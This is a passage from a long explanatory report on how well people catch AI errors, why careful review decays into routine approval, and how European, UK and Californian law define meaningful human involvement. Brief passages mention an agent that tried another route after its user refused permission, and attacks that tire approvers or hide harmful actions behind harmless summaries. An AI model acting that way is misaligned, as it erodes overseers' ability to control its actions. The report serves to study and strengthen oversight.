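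Part of this was due to ordinary effort. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the same group solved 64%, against 42% for the others. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Most employers could only supply the money, because immediate feedback requires someone who already knows the right answer.

Payment alone may do little to improve accuracy. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes a separate experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised AI users' accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without AI reached 27% and were much more willing to admit that they didn't know the answer.

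Experience helped in the mammogram study, where the most experienced readers corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar pattern in a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who used an AI tool for skin conditions. The tool explained its reasoning in plain language, and a persuasive explanation made the public more likely to trust its verdict, whether or not it was right. This effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no detectable difference, perhaps because the sample of 48 was too small to reveal one.

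The skin study also found that people who saw the AI tool's answer before forming their own view deferred to it more. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the same result with heart sounds but didn't find it. The skin study is much larger, but the tasks differ, and a person who finds heart sounds hard to classify may give up a first guess easily. Interviewed for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw recommends that people form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it. That is sensible advice for someone who wants to keep their skills, but Shaw and Nave's experiments didn't test it. The evidence that it helps people catch errors is too mixed to rely on it as a safeguard.

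Other remedies depend on how people work with the AI system. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also receive training or use the model within a collaborative process. But better overall performance doesn't necessarily mean that doctors catch more errors, because a doctor who accepts everything from a good system will also score well.

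### From the laboratory to daily practice

The table gives average catch rates where an experiment allows one to be calculated.

| Task | Reviewers | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying heart sounds | 48 doctors and final-year students | 58% in the last block | 10% to 21% in the first block | Guessing would catch 50% |
| Solving puzzles with a chatbot | 238 people | 20% | 7% | The wrong answers were ones that people often give unaided |
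| The same, with 30 seconds per puzzle | 228 people | 28% | 33% | Some rejections may be timeouts |
| The same, with payment and feedback | 238 people | 42% | 8% | Feedback requires someone who has the answer |
| Editing drafted replies to patients | 20 primary care doctors | About 33% | Not reported | Only four faulty drafts |
| Rating mammograms | 27 radiologists | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 18% to 20% | The AI system was simulated |
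| Diagnosing written cases with faulty advice | 44 doctors with AI training | Not measured | Not measured | The score covers sound and faulty advice together |
| Treating patients according to AI labels | 105 and 118 doctors | Not measured | Not measured | An invented disease, with no other information |

These figures can't be taken as the catch rates of working hospitals, because faults were far more common in the experiments than they are likely to be in a system an organisation has chosen to use. About a fifth of the drafted replies and half of the chatbot's answers were faulty. A reviewer who meets one faulty item in 200 has much less reason to stay alert. Schlicker and colleagues also expect tiredness, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in a clinic than in their quiet room.

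Other differences help reviewers in real workplaces. A doctor on a ward can read the patient's history, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and will have to answer for a mistake. Participants in most of these experiments had no one to ask and faced few consequences for mistakes. It is therefore unclear whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low, and the answer probably differs between workplaces.

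In daily practice, people can also choose not to use the AI system's work at all. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages over ten months, in which clinicians used an available AI draft about 20% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similarly low uptake in pilot schemes, where clinicians needed to edit nearly all of the drafts before sending them. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that many doctors given AI-enabled stethoscopes in a large NHS trial did not use them consistently.

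Usage figures don't show whether clinicians are catching errors in AI drafts. A clinician who ignores four drafts out of five may be screening out the faulty ones, or may find it quicker to start again because drafts are often longer than the replies clinicians write themselves. The amount of editing doesn't show it either, since several of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation edited a faulty draft and sent it with the error still in it.

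The experiments also involved small outputs, such as a label, a number or a few paragraphs. A doctor can compare a drafted reply with the patient's record in a couple of minutes. Nobody had to review anything like the water company's 30-page report, with its hundreds of claims and a fault visible only in the pump logs. Shaw describes the puzzle experiments as a demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild", and plans field studies in medicine, law and education.

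The errors may also be unrepresentative. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find tempting, and a current model would rarely get such puzzles wrong unless told to. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain could be harder to spot, because developers and users tend to find the obvious ones first. A catch rate measured with GPT-4o may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same people would catch a newer model's errors.

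## Why does careful review turn into routine approval?

An organisation can start with a reviewer like Maria and end up with one like Daniel without anyone deciding that it should. Most experiments on AI errors tested people over a short session, so we can learn little from them about how this happens. Much of the evidence comes from older research on people who search images, examine patents or monitor industrial plants. This research suggests several causes, which need different remedies.

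### Rare faults

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need more convincing before they report a target.

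Other researchers have replicated the effect many times. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when those targets appear in 10% of pictures or fewer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of an airport bag-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

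Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment with medical images in which rare targets were no harder to find, even for novices. The researchers suggest their task may have been too easy.

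The effect is also hard to cure. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms. Part of the difficulty may be that people's minds drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

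Reading a report isn't much like scanning a suitcase, so these experiments can't show how far the effect applies to tasks like spotting a wrong date in a pump log. If it does apply, a better AI system will lower its reviewers' catch rate even if they try as hard as before. The better system would still be worth having, because fewer faults would get past review. At the 2005 miss rates, reviewers checking 1,000 items would miss 16 faults if 100 items were faulty, and 3 if 10 were faulty. But they would catch 7 faults instead of 84, so their review would add much less to the system's own accuracy.

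### Anchoring and fluent text

A reviewer usually sees the AI system's answer before forming a view, and the answer can pull the reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen 65.

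An AI system's answer is far more informative than a wheel of fortune, so reviewers are often right to move towards it. But their opinion is then no longer an independent check. Anchoring can also change what reviewers compare the work with. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who does this may review the plan carefully but barely check the code. Asking reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's should help, though the experiments on AI errors gave mixed results.

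Fluent text creates a separate problem by removing a cue that helped reviewers decide where to look. Polish is now a poor guide to care, as the economists Fahn and Li also argue. Suppose 20% of reports are careless, and that 60% of the careless ones look untidy, compared with 10% of the careful ones. A reviewer who reads only the untidy reports reads 20% of the pile and finds 60% of the careless work. If AI then makes every report tidy, a reviewer who reads 20% of the pile can expect to find only 20% of the careless work. The chance that a tidy report is careless also doubles, from 10% to 20%, so a reviewer who still finds tidiness reassuring will be too trusting.

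In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report. Fahn and Li write that the report contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that didn't exist. The errors were easy to confirm once somebody checked, but readers would have had no reason to check based on the writing alone.

### More work than time

Suppose a careful check takes 12 minutes, so a reviewer with a seven-hour day can do 35. If an AI system produces 200 items a day, the reviewer has 2.1 minutes for each.

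The reviewer could check 35 items properly and approve the other 165 unread. If a careful check catches 70% of faults and the reviewer picks the 35 at random, they will catch about 12% of all faults. Glancing at all 200 is better only if a two-minute glance catches more than 12%. Checking the 35 would also give the company a rough idea of how common faults are across all 200. But the reviewer would have to admit that nobody had looked at the other 165, whereas 200 quick approvals look like a complete review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure gets through.

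In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, the information management researchers Tate and Yang describe this problem in offices. They say that the creator of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed the split. Someone with no expertise can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to correct it. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". If these reviewers resign, the junior colleagues who replace them may trust the AI system more readily. Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion with people from industry, so the percentages are impressions, not measurements.

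Patent offices provide better evidence. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### Limiting what comes in

Naito argues that institutions open to everyone, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, can't solve this problem just by hiring. For a review to be substantive, the work must satisfy

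*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the time the reviewers have. In the example, *V* × *L* is 2,400 minutes a day and *C* is 420. Six reviewers would have 2,520 minutes, which is just enough. But if the number of items grew by 30% a year, the six would fall behind in about ten weeks. Doubling the team to 12 would buy another 2.6 years, and doubling it again would buy 2.6 more. Halving the growth rate would be as useful as a large round of hiring, because 12 reviewers could then keep up for 5.3 years instead of 2.8.

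Naito therefore proposes to limit the work that reaches reviewers. The obvious way would be to admit the best submissions, but people would have to spend review time choosing them, and an AI system that chose them would make errors of its own. Flow-by-Flow avoids judging content altogether:

1. A computer estimates how much work each submission will cause by counting features such as claims, pages and references.
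2. The institution fixes the number of hours its reviewers spend on review, and carries unfinished work over to the next period.
3. Anyone who submits more items than their allowance, or unusually heavy ones, must pay for each extra item with a verified person's time, for example by waiting.

The third rule uses time rather than a fee because a rich company could easily pay an amount that would shut out other people. Parts of the scheme already exist. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth, and in 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

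The cap protects reviewers from overload but can leave applicants waiting. Naito shows that if demand keeps growing at a compound rate, the institution must either admit an ever smaller share of it or let the queue grow without limit. Naito argues that overload rations careful review anyway, and that an open rule is easier to challenge than a hidden decline in quality. This is persuasive for a patent office, where applicants can keep an early filing date while they wait, but less so for a court, where someone may need a decision this month.

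People could also use AI to rewrite submissions so that they score well on whatever the computer counts. In Naito's simulations, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone, but this advantage disappears in most of the simulations if the scheme's effect fades within about six years. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time. It also isn't meant for organisations that control their own workload, such as the water company, which could ask its AI system for fewer reports.

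### Incentives to approve

Reviewers may have little reason to check carefully even when they have enough time. Fahn and Li point out that employers judge people by visible output, such as documents and slides, which AI has made easy to produce. Checking is still slow, and a reviewer who spends an afternoon confirming that a report is sound produces nothing new that an employer can see.

Procedures can make approval the easier choice. US patent examiners must give reasons when they reject a claim, but they usually don't have to when they allow it. An approval screen can work the same way, with one button for approving and a form for rejecting. If the form takes 15 minutes, a reviewer with 200 items a day loses the time it would take to review seven others whenever they reject one. Requiring reasons for a rejection is reasonable, because the person who submitted the work needs to know what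 to fix. But if approvals need no reasons, a reviewer who is behind can catch up by approving.

Reviewers may also expect more blame for disagreeing with an AI system than for agreeing with it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker imagines an expert who overrules an AI system, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. The expert might think it less risky to agree next time. Tucker suggests this only as a possibility and gives no data on how often it happens.

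Paying reviewers more for finding rare faults can help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied between targets than when all targets earned the same. How often a target appeared still affected performance more than its reward did, so such payments would probably reduce the prevalence effect without removing it.

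Adding a second check can also weaken the first. Fahn and Li cite evidence that people reduce their own scrutiny when an algorithm has already checked the work. The two checks together then catch fewer faults than you would expect from their separate catch rates.

### Approval fatigue

An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times during a task. Most requests are harmless, and after a while many users approve them without paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this "approval fatigue". Hospitals have a similar problem with computer alerts, which doctors become less likely to accept the more they receive.

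In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work in software described giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. After one participant refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the participant couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or tiredness rather than growing trust. A tool that stopped requesting permission for anything its user always approved might remove requests that the user had never really considered.

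Oversight can be tiring in itself. Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because those workers may also have had harder jobs.

Tired approvers can also affect the AI system, because developers often train models on human feedback and treat approval as a sign of success. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that if users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review harder. The paper does not measure this effect. Attackers might also exploit careless approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers out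 or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower cause in 1983. *Ironies of Automation* considered factories and aircraft in which a computer ran the process and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers often automated a task because they thought people did it badly, then asked those same people to supervise the computer. The operators were left with the parts the designers couldn't automate, which were often the hardest.

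Operators who only monitor an automated process also get less practice at running it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching a screen, an operator may be a beginner again, yet usually has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than normal. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, which the next generation would never acquire.

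Watching doesn't keep people alert. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Managers sometimes made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The best-known evidence of skill loss from modern AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths, and used it on only some days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after,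 on days without the tool, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that the busier schedule may have left doctors more tired or with less time. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

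Another of the study's results fits this explanation. In the later period, doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it beforehand. This difference could be due to chance, but a heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection whether or not doctors used the tool. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop on days without the tool remained, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In a later reply to critics, they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

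A Norwegian trial didn't find the same drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped. The margin of error includes a drop of up to about five points, so the trial doesn't rule out a smaller loss of skill than the Polish study suggested. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the tool, but after they stopped, their results were about the same as before they started, after adjustment for differences between patients.

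So it remains unclear whether a few months with AI make experienced doctors worse at finding growths by themselves. Neither study measured whether the doctors became worse at catching the AI tool's errors. A few months is also short compared with the years Bainbridge had in mind, or with the career of a doctor who never learns to work without the tool. Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable tool may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let people lose the skills they need when the tool is missing or wrong.

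### What design can change

Sending reviewers fewer items addresses two of these causes, the lack of time and the rarity of faults. Suppose two of the 200 daily items are faulty, and simple rules can automatically clear 165 low-risk ones. The reviewer then has 12 minutes for each of the remaining 35. If both faulty items are among them, nearly 6% of what the reviewer sees is faulty instead of 1%. But nobody reviews the other 165, so the rules need testing too. Some coding agents use a language model instead of rules to decide which actions to allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that users may have little or no control over how such a model decides.

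Organisations can also change what they reward, and ask reviewers to note what they checked before each approval. Someone would need to check these notes occasionally, because a reviewer can copy out a standard sentence without thinking.

Practice without AI is the usual remedy for loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work or train with the AI tool switched off. Simulators let doctors practise without any patient having to go without a useful tool.

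Other causes become stronger as AI improves. Faults become rarer, and people do the work themselves less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Hallsworth mentions a related argument that the more accurate an AI system is, the more it costs to pay someone to supervise it. One reason comes from the earlier cost-of-checking model, in which each missed fault had to cost the reviewer £2,500 to make checking worthwhile when 1% of items were faulty. If 0.1% were faulty, it would have to cost £25,000.

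Practice also can't give reviewers a skill that people never had. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65% and the leading model of 2026 about 94%. A chemist who practised every week would keep their skills but often couldn't tell which of the model's answers were wrong, unless those answers were easier to check than to find.

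## What does the law count as meaningful human involvement?

An organisation whose reviewers approve everything may be breaking the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. European regulators still treat a decision as solely automated if a person signed it but their involvement was only a token gesture.

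The water company's report on its pumping station falls outside Article 22 because it isn't a decision about a person, though an engineer who signed it might have professional duties to check it. But suppose the company also offers cheaper bills to customers in hardship and uses an AI system to score the applications. Article 22 applies if a clerk refuses everyone with a low score without looking further, but not if the clerk weighs up each application, because the decision is then the clerk's.

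According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the company could then make these decisions only if they were necessary for a contract with the customer, authorised by law or made with the customer's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can give their side, contest the result and demand that a person step in. The company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

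These duties give companies a reason to claim that a person made the decision. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court held that the right to information about a decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions, so a customer's right to an explanation can depend on how much a clerk did. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and that the people affected still have an interest in an explanation. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which granted a request for this information in 2020 although the decision wasn't solely automated.

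### The European regulators' test

Under the regulators' guidelines on Article 22 (2017, revised 2018), human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. When organisations assess a system's risks to privacy, they should record how far people are involved and at what stage.

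A clerk with no power to overrule the score would clearly fail this test. It is harder to judge a clerk who has the power, the training and the whole file, but has never disagreed with a score. That could mean the clerk never checks the scores, or that the scores are good.

### What Uber couldn't show

A court in Amsterdam had to deal with this problem after Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. In BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a Serbian law firm describes the process that Uber said it had followed:

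1. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud.
2. Two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols told them to analyse other facts besides the software's findings, to confirm or rule out fraud.

Uber described a substantive review by two people with authority and instructions to look beyond the software. The lower court accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers hadn't contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

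In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for temporarily blocked drivers whom Uber's risk team had spoken to before deciding whether to make the block permanent. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the team worked in Kraków.

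The court concluded that Uber hadn't shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, stresses that this conclusion overturned the lower court's finding on human review.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court thought the interview made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

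The court found that Uber, which held the records, hadn't shown that its risk team did anything other than approve everything the software flagged. It didn't find that the team had in fact approved everything. Requiring Uber to provide the proof helps drivers a great deal, because they can't see what happens in an office in Kraków. But we can't tell from the ruling whether the reviews were nominal or just badly documented.

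The interview was also fairly weak evidence, because someone could interview a driver and then deactivate the account whatever the driver had said. Data on how often the team cleared drivers would have been more useful. If Uber had shown that its staff reinstated 150 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged, the court would have struggled to call the review symbolic, although the figure wouldn't show that those 150 drivers were the innocent ones.

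Uber was also slow to give the drivers the information that the court had ordered. In October 2023, the lower court found that it had failed to comply, and ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* gives the cost. (ADCU is the drivers' union.)

In 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It fined Uber for making fully automated decisions and failing to inform drivers properly. Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators.

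Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The fine shows how expensive a breach of Article 22 can be, but it is little help in judging how much review is enough because, according to the regulators, there was none.

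### Scores that other people rely on

A decision can also pass through two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks and landlords use to judge whether a person is likely to pay. In 2018, a person with a negative score asked SCHUFA for more information about it, but the company treated the workings of its system as a trade secret (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

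In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the organisation using it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. A credit-scoring agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just because someone at the bank makes the final choice.

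This test depends on how closely the outcome follows the score, while the guidelines mainly concern the reviewer's powers and abilities. The Court of Justice gave no percentage for "strongly". A close match does not prove that the review was nominal. If a score is right 98% of the time, a loan officer who checks every file and makes no mistakes will still agree with it 98% of the time.

### The UK's rule and its hiring managers

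Since 5 February 2026, the UK has had its own version of Article 22. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the new rules on such decisions as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A company can now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs people, lets them respond and contest the result, and gives them access to a human reviewer. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

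Parliament didn't define "meaningful". In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO proposes that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
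- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says a person should review every decision about an individual before the organisation applies it. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody reviews the decisions in between. It also isn't enough that people designed the system, or that a person will look at a case if a customer complains. The ICO also wants organisations to record how a person was involved.

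In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this review as meaningful human involvement. But nothing in the example distinguishes a manager who might have decided against the warning from one who issues a warning every time.

The ICO's study of recruitment is more revealing because it examines what managers did. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers were supposed to look at each candidate's score and choose who went through, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It concluded that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

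One case study describes a tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but concentrates on the greens, glances at the reds and rejects them. According to the ICO, the rejected candidates received a solely automated decision, even though a person clicked the button.

The same manager can therefore give one candidate a substantive review and another a nominal one. This determines which errors the manager can catch. Suppose a tool marks 100 of 1,000 applicants green and 900 red, and it has wrongly scored 10 of the greens and 45 of the reds. A manager who checks the greens perfectly and rejects the reds at a glance will catch 10 of the 55 errors, or 18%, and the 45 people wrongly marked red will lose their chance at the job.

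The ICO doesn't require anyone to read the 900 applications. An employer can let the tool reject people without human review only if the employer applies the safeguards.

SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that these findings come from over 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator. The ICO doesn't say how many fell short, so the study can't show how common nominal review is. Employers that volunteer may well be more careful than the rest, in which case nominal review would be more common among employers overall than in this group.

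The findings also cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the new guidance's likely effects, cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of UK businesses with digital personal data reported making automated decisions. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. But most of the employers in the recruitment study used the same label, often wrongly. In another survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but some of the hiring managers in the recruitment study could honestly have said the same.

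The ICO's criteria are still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over its work on 30 September. The regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming", so the final version had apparently not appeared by then. According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), a statutory code on the same subject is also in preparation.

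Parallel rules for law enforcement in the *Data Protection Act 2018* let ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. The rules also let the police dispense with the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The person may already have suffered the effects of the decision by then.

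### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with how developers build AI systems. It covers those the Act classifies as high-risk, which include many systems for hiring, lending and education. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
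- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but the Act names automation bias, which it describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. The 2021 draft already contained this clause. Biber, writing about that draft, calls it promising but argues that human oversight can't by itself make a system legitimate.

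The duty is also quite weak, because developers only have to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. A developer might try to comply by adding a warning to the screen and a page to the manual. There is little reason to think this would be enough, since faulty advice misled even the doctors who had taken a course on AI.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on a camera to a database. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. This requires people to carry out a check, not just to be able to. But when two approvals are required, one can still add nothing, as Daniel's did at the water company.

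Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers find. Under Article 9, developers must test that a high-risk system complies with the Act's requirements, which include effective oversight. A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring developers to test the system together with the people who will oversee it. However, the Act doesn't say how to run such a test or what share of errors overseers must catch.

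An amendment has postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime, so an employer already needs to know whether its hiring managers read the applications.

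### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses must tell people before using it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

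A business avoids these duties if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This is clearer than most of the European wording. The manager who glanced at the red candidates would fail the test, because a glance at a colour isn't an analysis of the output and other relevant information. However, the final rules are narrower than an earlier draft, which also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. That draft would have been closer to the SCHUFA ruling, since it could have included a score that a loan officer considers properly but usually follows. The final rules impose no duties on a business that can show a real analysis, however influential the score is.

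### Evidence of practice

The table compares the main requirements. It leaves out the SCHUFA ruling, which concerns the influence of a score and sets no standard for reviewers.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing | Evidence of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | All the relevant data | While making the decision | Actual influence on the result, and a record of how far people are involved |
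| Amsterdam's Uber ruling | Not enough without evidence that staff used it | Not decisive | The driver's side of the story helped | Before the deactivation | An explanation of what staff did, or signs such as an interview |
| ICO's draft guidance | Discretion to alter the decision | Trained to understand the system and its risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect | Involvement in every decision, with a record |
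| EU AI Act | Can override or stop the system | Competent, trained and aware of automation bias | Enough to interpret the output | While the system is in use | None in Article 14, apart from the double check for remote identification |
| California's rules | Can make or change the decision | Can interpret and use the output | The output and anything else relevant | While making the decision | The reviewer must actually analyse the output |

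The AI Act mostly requires that the conditions for a good review exist, so an organisation could satisfy much of it before anyone had reviewed anything. The guidelines, the ICO's draft and California's rules also require the reviewer to do something, and the Amsterdam court wanted evidence that the reviewer had done it.

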